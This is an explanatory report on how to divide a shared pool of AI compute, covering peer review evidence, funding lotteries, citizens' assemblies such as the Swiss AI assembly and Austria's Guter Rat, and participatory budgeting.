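The United States has tried a faster form of peer review. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give researchers access to government supercomputers and to chips, models and credits from companies. The pilot has since supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk. Applicants write no more than three pages. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that at least two reviewers read each proposal in a roughly monthly cycle. A committee then matches the successful proposals to machines, and winners hear within three months. Small trial projects need only an online form and get a decision within two weeks.

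Officials choose the themes, and they have changed them often. In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot favoured work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, such as testing models, making them easier to interpret and protecting them from attack. Fit with this theme was the first criterion listed, and projects in areas such as health or the environment were secondary. By May 2024, according to the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024), AI safety was listed alongside cancer and health, agriculture and infrastructure, manufacturing, and the environment. Most of the focus areas that Dahan and colleagues presented in January 2026 were AI methods. Cancer and agriculture no longer appeared by name, and interpretability, security and trust were grouped with AI for scientific discovery in one of the six areas.

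Of the 100 people in the example pool, the 25 who favour AI safety would have done best under the first call. Under the second, all three groups had a named theme. By 2026, the crop researchers would have had to present their work as something else, perhaps as an advance in combining AI with simulations. None of these changes happened because reviewers discovered that one kind of project was better than another.

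The companies that donate resources also have some influence. NAIRR's matching committee includes a representative of every supplier, although applicants who want only government machines can ask to stay hidden from the other suppliers. Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", which shows that the supply of donated compute can be interrupted. NSF is now building a permanent version of NAIRR and has awarded $35 million over five years to establish and run an operations centre (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2026).

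### How much do reviewers agree?

Once officials have set the goals, reviewers still have to rank the projects. The ranking is worth little if another group of equally qualified reviewers would have produced a very different one.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications. The scores showed no agreement about which applications were better. Two reviewers who read the same application gave scores no more alike than two who read different ones. Reviewers also disagreed about how many weaknesses justified a poor score.

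The experiment by Pier and colleagues is good evidence about choices among strong applicants, but not about peer review as a whole. All 25 applications had won NIH funding, some after revision, and it is harder to agree on the order of 25 good proposals than to tell good proposals from bad ones. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed with real review data that agreement can drop to zero when researchers look only at the best proposals. Across the full range of proposals, they put reliability above 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

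In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested their review process by sending 882 submitted papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran the process again. Proposals are probably harder to judge than finished papers, since nobody knows the results yet.

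Using more reviewers helps, and a standard formula shows how much. Suppose each score is the project's true quality plus an error, and that reviewers make their errors independently. The reliability of a single reviewer, r, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. Averaging the scores of k reviewers leaves the variation in quality as it was but divides the variation from error by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

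R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, three reviewers have a combined reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. The last column below expresses reliability in a more intuitive form, assuming that quality and errors both follow a bell curve.

| Reviewers per project | Reliability of the average | Chance that the better of two projects scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 73% |
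| 10 | 0.71 | 82% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 85% |

Three reviewers would pick the better project slightly less than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 16 reviewers. If all 702 Canadian applications had 16 reviewers each, 100 volunteers would each have to write about 112 reviews, compared with 21 if each application had three. The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on r, and in a field where r is 0.4, six are enough to reach 0.8.

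Renewals can prolong the effect of a reviewer's mistake. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*, award holders can renew for up to two consecutive years without another scientific review, and the Alliance reuses the old score. This saves everyone work, but a project that had a lucky first review can benefit from it for up to three years.

### Do high scores predict good results?

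Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers have also compared their scores with what the projects later achieved. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among these funded grants, a score that was worse by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. These differences remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's institution, career stage and record of publications and grants, so the reviewers had apparently seen something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

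Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They noted that success rates had fallen so far that only applications in the best 20% now had a realistic chance of funding. Among funded grants in that range, scores were poor predictors of which ones would be productive.

The two results are compatible, since reviewers can be decent at separating strong proposals from weak ones but poor at ranking the strong ones. This makes them less useful when compute is scarce. A funder that can support half of its applicants needs reviewers mainly to find the weaker half, but one that can support only a tenth needs them to distinguish among strong proposals, which they don't seem able to do.

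Neither study could observe what rejected proposals would have achieved, and both measured success by publications, citations or patents. A method that prevents an AI accident might do badly on all three. Reviewers' judgements are easier to check for compute awards than for grants, because many compute awards last only a year. An organiser could compare scores with results every year, and could also test the reviewers by giving computing time to a few randomly chosen projects scored just below the cutoff.

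### The penalty for new ideas

Averaging more scores does not remove a bias that reviewers share. It can also hide the bias, because reviewers with the same prejudice agree with each other and so look reliable.

Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) tested for such a bias in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran a real competition for research ideas at a medical school, randomly assigned 142 reviewers to 150 proposals, and hid the applicants' names. Each proposal had about 15 reviewers, far more than usual. They measured novelty by checking how many of a proposal's pairs of medical subject terms had never appeared together in earlier publications. A one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by about 4.5 percentile points.

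That is a modest penalty for most proposals, but it could easily decide the outcome in a competition where only the top tenth win. The reviewers may have been right, since new combinations of ideas may fail more often and the experiment recorded only scores, not results. But the penalty is a problem for a funder that wants a few big successes and can tolerate many failures, even if the average novel project is worse. Canada's rules may add to the penalty, because an unfamiliar method makes it harder to show that a project is feasible and to justify an exact amount of computing time.

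Reviewers in the experiment also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own area of expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. This seems to be the opposite of the common worry that specialists will favour their own field. If the result holds elsewhere, a field with true specialists on its committee could lose compute to a field with generalists on its committee.

### The cost of applying, and of asking for too much

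Applicants do most of the work that peer review requires. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett, Clarke and Graves, 2013) surveyed Australian scientists who had applied to the country's main medical research funder. A new proposal took 38 working days on average and a resubmission took 28. The 3,727 proposals in that funding round took an estimated 550 working years in total, worth AU$66 million in salaries. About four-fifths of the proposals failed. Spending longer on a proposal did not noticeably improve its chances.

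Compute applications are shorter and should take much less time. If each of the 702 Canadian applications took one working week, the total would be about 15 working years. That is tolerable for a national system but a lot for a single pool of 1,000 GPU-years. The work also falls unevenly, since rich universities can pay staff to help write applications.

ACCESS, the programme that shares out time on many US academic supercomputers, limits this burden by scaling the paperwork to the size of the request. The smallest projects need only an abstract, the next level needs one page, and the level above that needs three to five. Only the largest requests go to a full panel, which meets twice a year. If another funder has already reviewed the science, ACCESS reviewers do not judge its merit again. They also ignore how much computing time is available. When their recommendations add up to far more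 than the machines can supply, staff apply a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF funding.

When computing time is free, people are also tempted to ask for more than they need. The Alliance reports that most of its applicants request too much GPU time and then underuse it. It says this is because needs are hard to estimate, which is surely part of the explanation. But its CPU formula also rewards large requests, because if two applications have the same score, the one with the larger request always gets more.

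Suppose two applicants have equally good projects that each need 100 GPU-years, and the funder has only 100 to divide in proportion to their requests. If both are honest, they get 50 each. If one asks for 300, that applicant gets 75 and the other gets 25. The honest applicant learns to exaggerate next time. Once everyone exaggerates, a figure like Canada's 31% is no longer a good measure of how much useful work went undone.

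Technical reviewers can catch the worst exaggerations, and the Alliance considers past use. ACCESS also gives small and medium projects at most half of their credits at the start and the rest after a progress report. Projects forfeit whatever they have not used by the end, and holders of the largest awards may get less next time if they leave a lot unused. These rules discourage projects from requesting compute they cannot use. They do much less to discourage requests for compute that a project can use but doesn't need, since anyone can keep chips busy with extra experiments.

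### Three remedies and their results

Hiding applicants' names should stop reviewers from rewarding reputation. Nakamura and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers on peer review outcomes*. Reviewers assessed 1,200 NIH applications, 400 from Black scientists and 800 from white scientists, both with and without identifying details. With the details included, white applicants scored 0.2 standard deviations better than Black applicants with matched applications. Removing the details cut the gap to 0.1, because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. Familiar names and institutions may have earned some applicants extra credit, but those applicants' proposals may also have relied more on the details that were removed. Some reviewers could still guess who had applied.

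Telescope time resembles compute more closely than grant money does, because unused time can't be recovered. The Hubble Space Telescope began hiding applicants' names from reviewers in 2018. In *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, Johnson and Kirk (2020) found that men had usually had a higher success rate before the change, but in the first anonymous round women succeeded 8.7% of the time and men 8.0%. Only about 40 proposals won in that round, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

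Compute reviewers have good reason to want to know who is applying, since an inexperienced team can waste a lot of chip time. Hubble's panels rank proposals on their science before looking at the teams. They can then reject a proposal because of its team, but they can't move it up the list. A compute pool could do the same. It would need a different way to take account of past usage, perhaps by showing the records to technical staff but not to the scientific reviewers.

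Another remedy deals with the shortage of reviewers by making every applicant review other applications. The ALMA radio telescope in Chile uses this method, called distributed review, for most of its proposals and collects about ten reviews of each. If r is 0.2, ten reviewers give a reliability of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for a panel of three. Distributed review would lose that advantage only if applicants were much worse judges than the panel.

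The evidence suggests that expert reviewers cannot pick the best uses. *Distributed peer review enhanced with machine learning and natural language processing* (Kerzendorf et al., 2020) reports a trial at the European Southern Observatory in which applicants ranked one another's proposals alongside the normal panels. The applicants' rankings agreed with the panel's about as well as the panel's own members agreed with each other. This result does not show that either group can identify the best science.

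Applicants do have a motive to mark down their rivals. An organiser can reduce it by sorting applicants into groups and having each group review another group's applications, so that nobody affects the ranking of their own group. Some schemes also reward reviewers whose rankings are close to the consensus. That discourages sabotage and laziness, but it gives reviewers a reason to guess what others will think, which is likely to hurt unusual proposals. Distributed review also can't supply knowledge that the applicants lack. A pool with 50 medical applications and two on crop disease would have few people able to judge the two on crop disease.

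Partial lotteries are based on the finding that reviewers are better at spotting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. Reviewers remove the weak applications, and the funder draws lots among some or all of the rest. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard et al., 2022) describes a version that uses a statistical model to estimate each proposal's rank and the uncertainty in that rank. The foundation funds proposals that are clearly above the funding line, rejects those clearly below it, and draws lots among the rest.

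A lottery cannot pick better projects than an accurate ranking would, but it is quick and impartial, and it gives an unusual idea that passes review the same chance as a conventional one. In theory it also saves applicants' time, because polishing a proposal that is already good enough for the draw does not improve its chances. Gross and Bergstrom found this effect in a mathematical model (*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, 2019).

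Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award its Explorer grants, which support unconventional ideas. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants, and most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 25% did not, but only 40% accepted one for other types of grant. Support was higher among applicants who had won. Fewer than two in five of those invited took part, so the true level of support could be quite different.

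A draw is more complicated when projects need different amounts of compute. Suppose medicine gets 600 GPU-years of the example pool, and reviewers cannot choose between three projects: cancer (400 GPU-years), dementia (300) and antibiotics (300). The organisers draw the three in random order and fund each one that still fits. If cancer comes up first, it runs alone and 200 GPU-years go unused. If either of the others comes up first, cancer no longer fits, and dementia and antibiotics both run. Cancer therefore gets funded a third of the time and each of the smaller projects two-thirds of the time, even though all three entered on equal terms. The organisers could adjust the odds, or keep a list of small projects to fill the gap. But somebody must decide that medicine gets 600 GPU-years before they can hold this draw. If all five projects went into a single draw, chance would help decide how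 much compute went to medicine, AI safety and crops.

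## Can randomly chosen citizens set the priorities?

Expert reviewers cannot settle how much compute medicine should get, because they can know a great deal about cancer without knowing how much it matters compared with AI safety. A citizens' assembly puts this question to residents picked by lottery, a method called sortition. McKinney and Chwalisz (2025), in *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, define such bodies as cross-sections of the people affected who take part in a structured discussion run by independent facilitators.

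### How an assembly works

In November 2025, a research centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each step.

The wording of the organiser's opening question limits what the members can decide. For a compute pool, "What should AI be for?" invites a list of hopes. "How should we divide 1,000 GPU-years between medicine, AI safety and crop research?" makes the members give numbers, but leaves no room for a fourth goal.

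The organisers then chose the members by a two-stage lottery. The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the organisers wrote to all of them. Of the 734 people who filled in the questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would come close to quotas for age, sex, education and political position. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement in the same way.

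The members spent much of the first weekend hearing an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, questioning two members of parliament and listening to other experts. Some assemblies also hear from interested parties. At Stuttgart's climate assembly, companies and environmental associations could give short presentations. *Bürgerrat Klima*, Fraunhofer IRB's evaluation of that assembly, recommended a narrower topic, written material early on and more time for questions.

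After the briefings, the Swiss members worked in small groups and identified eight clusters of issues, which they later cut to five. Five groups each drafted objectives and proposals for one issue. On the last day the whole assembly debated the drafts, edited the text on a large screen and voted where it could not agree. It finished with 20 proposals.

A public authority that commissions an assembly normally publishes a response accepting or rejecting the recommendations. No authority had promised to respond to the Swiss assembly, and its organisers offered the proposals as a basis for political discussion.

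### Luck, quotas and refusals

Suppose organisers drew 100 people at random from the whole public, without quotas, and everyone agreed to come. If a group makes up a share p of the public, the probability that n draws include no one from it is (1 − p)^n. For a group that is 1% of the public, such as people with a particular illness, this probability is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Chance can also reverse a majority. If 55% of the public prefers one option, the number of its supporters among 100 randomly chosen members will average 55, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. Supporters will hold fewer than 50 seats about 13% of the time and exactly 50 about 5% of the time.

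| Members | Chance that a 1% group is absent | Chance that a 55% majority becomes a minority |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 21% |
| 50 | 61% | 20% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 150 | 22% | 9% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | less than 0.1% |

An assembly of a thousand members would nearly eliminate both problems, but they could not all talk to one another, though AI facilitators might make larger gatherings workable. Chance in who is selected matters even more when the assembly divides a budget. If 15% of the public favours crop research, its supporters will usually hold between 8 and 22 of the 100 seats. If every member gave a hundredth of the pool to their favourite goal, crop research would usually get between 80 and 220 GPU-years.

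Quotas remove this luck for the traits they cover. Organisers could ask volunteers which goal they favour and reserve 60, 25 and 15 seats accordingly, although volunteers might then lie to improve their chances. A quota can also guarantee a seat to the 1% group, but one person can't convey the range of opinion within it.

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. Suppose 160 of 200 volunteers have degrees, and an assembly of 40 needs 20 people with degrees and 20 without. A graduate has a 12.5% chance of a seat, and a non-graduate has a 50% chance. Some inequality is unavoidable, but with several quotas, poorly designed selection software can leave a volunteer with an unusual combination of traits almost no chance.

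*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz, Gupta, Hennig and Procaccia, 2021) presents an algorithm that looks for whole assemblies that meet every quota, then assigns each one a probability of being chosen. It sets these probabilities to give the volunteer least likely to be selected the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. This is fair to volunteers, but it doesn't address the people who never volunteered.

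In Switzerland, only 2.5% of the people who got a letter were willing and able to attend. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 44% had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers. People on the political right were less likely to volunteer. The weighted draw brought the university share down to 37.5%, but it could not correct for traits that nobody had measured. If 10% of the public were very worried about AI and three times as likely as everyone else to volunteer, they would make up 25% of the volunteers, and balancing the assembly by age and sex might not change that.

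### An heiress's €25 million

Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress from the family behind the chemicals company BASF, decided to let strangers give away €25 million of her inheritance. The Nation (2024) reported that 10,000 randomly selected Austrians received a letter and a survey in January 2024. The survey asked, among other things, whether they thought wealth in Austria was fairly distributed. Almost 1,500 were interested, according to The Swiss Times' *Experiment* (2024). From these, the organisers chose 50 people, including some with different attitudes to wealth, for a council called the Guter Rat für Rückverteilung (Good Council for Redistribution).

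*Guter Rat für Rückverteilung* (Haselmayer and Schindler, 2024) is an evaluation of the process, written for the council. Engelhorn had put the money into a trust account before the first meeting. The members could fund anything except unconstitutional or inhumane causes, profit-making projects and political parties. They met on six weekends between March and June and received €1,200 for each, compared with €100 at Austria's climate assembly. If everyone attended every weekend, the payments came to €360,000, or 1.4% of the money the members were distributing.

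The high pay may have helped with recruitment. In the first survey, 43% of members said payment was an important reason for taking part. People with low incomes or little schooling mentioned it somewhat more often, but the groups were too small for the differences to be statistically significant.

The first two weekends were mostly lectures. The members then split into groups by theme, looked for organisations to support and negotiated the amounts. They funded 77 initiatives, according to CBS News. The grants averaged about €325,000 and ranged from €40,000 to €1.6 million (Aussiedlerbote's *Assets of BASF heiress Engelhorn to be distributed to 77 organizations*). The money supported women's refuges, homeless shelters and youth work, among other causes, and €1.07 million went to Attac Austria, which campaigns for economic reform (The Irish Times' *Austrian heiress gives away 25m fortune*,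 2024).

Nearly all the members who answered the final survey called the council a good or very good thing, and about nine in ten approved of the overall results. But 11 of the 50 members did not answer, and those who dropped out between the two surveys were mostly men with an interest in politics, so satisfaction across the whole council could be lower.

Interviewees also described some hard bargaining. One woman said that the mood worsened as the funding decisions approached, and that members began offering to support each other's proposals. In one group, two people insisted on a project that the others doubted, and the group settled on a much smaller grant. In another, one member praised the careful research, while a second described tired people approving one dominant man's ideas without scrutiny. About a fifth of respondents agreed that some members had too much influence.

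Compromises like these work better with money than with compute. A charity can usually do something useful with half a grant, but the cancer project in the example pool achieves nothing with half of its 400 GPU-years. If an assembly divided the pool among 77 recipients, each would get 13 GPU-years on average, and none of the five projects could run on that. In Winterthur, Switzerland, 38 residents also spread money widely, dividing CHF 378,901 among 43 cultural projects in 2025 (*Komitee Equal Shares*, 2025).

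The Guter Rat is the best evidence here that a randomly chosen group can divide a large sum on schedule and largely agree with the result. It is much weaker evidence that the group chose well, because the evaluation measured what members thought of the grants, and a foundation's staff might have found better uses for the money.

### The European Union's budget

The European Commission, which proposes the EU's long-term budget, tried an advisory version in 2025. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes how recruiters went door to door to find 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states. Over three weekends between March and May, the participants considered which EU-funded priorities and actions "bring the most added value to our common future". The budget covers 2028 to 2034 and comes to almost €2 trillion.

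The panel made 23 recommendations. The first called for a budget that would strengthen shared values, reduce inequality, protect the environment, make the economy more competitive and allow quick responses to crises, among other things. The members acknowledged that these aims could conflict, but they had not been asked to divide a fixed sum, so they didn't have to say what should get less.

This makes the panel's influence hard to measure. The European Commission published its budget proposal on July 16, 2025, and its page *Citizens help shape the EU's long-term budget* claims that the panel's insights "profoundly shaped" the proposal and lists measures that match the recommendations. But almost any EU budget would include something for competitiveness, the environment and poorer regions, so a match is weak evidence that the citizens changed anything. Democracy International, a campaign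 group that favours such panels, noted that the recommendations were grounded in current EU priorities.

The Commission could have shown the panel's influence by naming something it added to its funding plans, or dropped from them, because of the panel. When The Brussels Times asked for examples of recommendations that had become concrete actions, the Commission gave none (*European Commission completes long term EU budget with Citizens' Panel recommendations*, 2025). The Commission had also left the panel's suggested actions out of the annex to its proposal. Even if the panel did persuade the Commission, all 27 governments still have to agree on the budget.

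### Do members learn and change their minds?

In the Guter Rat's final survey, 15% of respondents said the discussions had changed their opinion and another 46% said this was partly true. The share active in a party, association or campaign group rose from 8% to 32%. Dissatisfaction with Austrian democracy also rose, from 16% to 29%. The survey had no control group, and the council ended on the day of the European election, so the election campaign may explain some of the change.

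Controlled evidence comes from deliberative polls, which are shorter than citizens' assemblies. A random sample of people answers the same questions before and after a weekend of briefing and discussion. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and Bradburn reported on more than 500 American voters who discussed five political issues over a long weekend. Supporters of the two parties moved much closer together than similar people in a control group did. In an earlier British poll on crime, which Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell described in *Considered Opinions* (2002), participants learned facts about the issue and changed their views.

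The discussions do change people's minds, but not necessarily for the better. If 10 of the 60 people who favour medical research switch to AI safety after a briefing, they may have understood a neglected risk or just heard one very good speaker. An organiser could test this, at roughly double the cost, by giving two assemblies the same question but different experts and facilitators, much as NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. If both assemblies arrived at about 500 GPU-years for medicine, the figure would deserve more trust than if one chose 300 and the other 700.

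### Assemblies on AI so far

The Swiss assembly came closest to discussing what AI resources should be for. Its members proposed a federal AI office, lasting funds for AI research, support for people who lose their jobs, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They wanted the research to cover social and ethical questions as well as technology, but did not say how much money it should get. On average, members viewed AI more favourably after the assembly than before.

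AI companies have mostly asked the public how models should behave. Landemore (2026), in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, lists several such exercises:

- In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a model's behaviour from about 1,000 Americans. A model trained on them was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles.
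- OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, a political theorist who advised the programme, thinks it never came close to what the company could have supported.
- Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 for online discussions of bullying in virtual reality, and held two smaller forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024.
- In 2025, an AI interviewer asked almost 81,000 users of Anthropic's Claude how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

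These exercises had little effect on the companies' decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from its public exercise to train a model it released. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new version of Claude's constitution in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts. The constitution sets out how the model should behave. None of the exercises let participants allocate any compute. In the 2025 interviews, participants could at least say what they wanted from AI, but they were already customers, and interviews cannot make participants such as a cancer patient and a safety researcher answer each other's arguments.

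Calls for proper assemblies multiplied in 2026. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, Landemore and Tang argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a global assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, could help rivals trust each other enough to slow down together. Landemore's earlier essay proposes a faster process, in which AI models would first consult the public worldwide and produce a draft within months. People would then improve the draft through online discussions, and national and global assemblies could later replace it. Landemore concedes that such a draft would have limited legitimacy and that the models writing it may flatten moral differences between societies.

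### Advice that governments ignore

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate is the best-known example of an assembly whose advice a government weakened. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 randomly chosen people worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. The members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three outright, and the government and parliament softened many more. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. When members graded the government's response in 2021, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

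The government's defenders can fairly say that voters had elected parliament to make laws and had not elected the 150. That objection is weaker for a compute pool, whose owner can hand over a fixed amount without giving anyone power over taxes or transport. Ovadya and colleagues provide a useful scale for how much power an organisation has handed over:

| Level | What it would mean for a compute pool |
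|---|---|
| 0 | The owner decides alone |
| 1 | An assembly advises and the owner does what it likes |
| 2 | The owner carries out the decision unless it uses a veto procedure set in advance |
| 3 | The decision binds the owner if it is feasible and within the assembly's remit |
| 4 | Binding assemblies also start automatically, for instance whenever the pool grows by half |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold assemblies |

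The EU panel was at level 1. The Guter Rat was effectively at level 3, and the trust account made Engelhorn's promise credible. But Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process can lock in a bad decision if the members were poorly informed or unrepresentative. An owner might therefore start with a tenth of the pool and hand over more if the first assembly goes well.

### Who chooses the question and the experts?

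Whoever pays for an assembly usually sets the question and chooses the speakers, which can influence the result even when the vote is fair. The EPFL AI Center organised the Swiss assembly and supplied its main expert, and the members then recommended lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. They may well have reached that view without EPFL's involvement. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but they could judge only the speakers they heard.

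A similar doubt applies to the Guter Rat. Engelhorn campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, the council spent two weekends on lectures about how wealth is distributed, and some of the grants went to groups that campaign for economic reform. However, Haselmayer and Schindler note that more than two-thirds of Austrians already considered the distribution unfair, so the grants may just reflect public opinion. About 90% of the members who responded found the experts balanced, yet about 40% would have liked, at least partly, to hear different ones. The evaluation suggests letting members help choose the experts, which requires some lead time.

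An open agenda does not solve the problem either. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a plan for a global event, predicts that AI safety would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. If so, an organiser has to choose between leaving out a risk that may be serious and adding a concern that the public may not share. For a compute pool, advocates of each goal could nominate speakers, and the assembly members could reserve one session for witnesses they choose themselves.

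### From wish lists to numbers

A fixed budget is the simplest cure for a wish list. Each member could write down a division of the 1,000 GPU-years that adds up to exactly 1,000, so that more for crops means less for something else. The assembly then needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose that, after deliberation, members who favour the same goal all write the same numbers:

| Members | Medicine | AI safety | Crops |
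|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who favour medicine | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| 25 who favour AI safety | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| 15 who favour crops | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Average of all 100 | 580 | 245 | 175 |
| Median of all 100 | 700 | 150 | 150 |

The average reflects everyone's view, but members can shift it by exaggerating. If the 15 crop supporters demand all 1,000 GPU-years for crops, the average for crops rises from 175 to 265. The median, the middle answer when all 100 are in order, would stay at 150. But 150 is what the 60 wanted, so the median gives the other 40 members no influence. The medians for the different problems may also not add up to 1,000, and the organisers would then have to rescale them. In an assembly, the crop supporters would have to justify their 1,000 to people they have spent several weekends with. That probably restrains some of them, but the vote-trading in Austria suggests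 it won't restrain everyone.

### Slow and expensive?

The Guter Rat took five months from the first letters to the last meeting. Leaving 1,000 GPUs idle for that long would waste about 417 GPU-years. An organiser can avoid this by holding the assembly before the pool opens and keeping the old division in force until members agree on a new one. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of sortition, argues that panels can reconvene quickly. That is plausible, since the organiser would not have to repeat recruitment and basic briefings, but lobbyists would also know whom to approach.

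Paying 100 members at the Guter Rat's rate for six weekends would cost €720,000 before staff, rooms and travel. The French convention cost more than €5 million, roughly a fifth of the example pool's value. That is too much to spend on dividing one pool for one year, but it would be easier to justify if the division applied for several years or to much more compute.

### Which decisions suit an assembly?

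*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, August 2026) usefully distinguishes four tasks. Xiyue thinks assemblies are very well suited to setting values, including how much risk a society should accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. They are also too slow to choose a response during an emergency, but they can limit in advance what officials may do.

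Under this approach, an assembly would divide a pool of compute between goals, and experts would choose the projects. The assembly could also allow the pool's manager to move up to 100 GPU-years to vaccine research if a pandemic began. After 60 days, the old division would return unless the members extended the change.

Xiyue bases the essay's argument on the nature of the tasks and gives no data on how well assemblies perform each one. The Guter Rat's members did choose individual recipients as well as broad themes. But a layperson can assess a women's refuge by visiting it or reading its accounts, which is much easier than judging whether a new method for detecting deception in AI models will work.

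Values and technical facts are also harder to separate than the four tasks suggest. Whether AI safety should get 150 or 250 GPU-years depends partly on how much people fear a catastrophe and partly on what the extra 100 GPU-years would achieve. If the only promising safety project needs 250, a grant of 150 would be wasted, however carefully the members weighed their values. Experts could give the assembly a short list of workable ways to divide the GPU-years, with an estimate of what each would achieve, but this would let them exclude divisions they disliked. Members should at least be able to ask for a division not on the list and hear why the experts think it would fail.

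Reviewing the pool's manager is simpler. An assembly that had given AI safety 250 GPU-years could meet again a year later and ask why safety projects had used only 180. It would need the usage records, and someone would have to explain why a project that made models both safer and more capable did or didn't count as safety research.

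## Can a public vote divide the compute fairly?

In participatory budgeting, anyone who wants to vote can choose among specific projects, each with a price, whereas an assembly leaves the decision to about a hundred people. Cities have used participatory budgeting for more than 35 years, and it is the closest existing model for letting the public divide a compute pool directly.

### From neighbourhood meetings to online ballots

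In 1988 the Workers' Party, a left-wing party with roots in labor unions, won the mayor's office in Porto Alegre, a city of about 1.2 million people in southern Brazil. Fewer than a fifth of Brazilian households had a sewer connection around that time. The new government invited residents to help decide which public works to pay for. *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality* (Gonçalves, 2013) describes the yearly cycle that became the model for other Brazilian cities.

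The cycle began with open meetings in each neighbourhood, where officials reported on the previous year's works, residents listed what they needed, and those present elected delegates. The delegates ranked each region's priorities, and a smaller council of elected residents settled the investment plan with the mayor's team. Besides the rankings, the council and the officials gave weight to poverty, the number of people a project would serve and how badly an area lacked the service, so drains for a poor district had an advantage over a nicer square for a richer one. The city legislature then voted on the budget, and the delegates monitored the construction. The mayor could still leave a project unbuilt, because Brazilian budgets permit spending without requiring it.

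Fewer than 1,000 people took part in the first two years. Attendance jumped to 8,000 in 1992, once the city had started building what participants had asked for at earlier meetings, and passed 20,000 a year by the end of the decade. By 2004, more than a quarter of Brazilians lived in a municipality that used the method. According to One Project, more than 10,000 cities worldwide have tried it.

Most European versions have replaced the meetings with a ballot. MacRae (2025), in *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages*, calls Poland a global leader in such schemes. Residents of Kraków, for example, voted for the Wisława Szymborska Park, which opened in the city centre in 2023. Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, divide the usual process into three phases. First, residents submit ideas and experts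 estimate the costs. Officials then remove ideas that are unworkable or duplicate others, and finally residents vote on the rest. Voters could pick up to two projects in Wrocław, three in Toulouse and ten in Warsaw.

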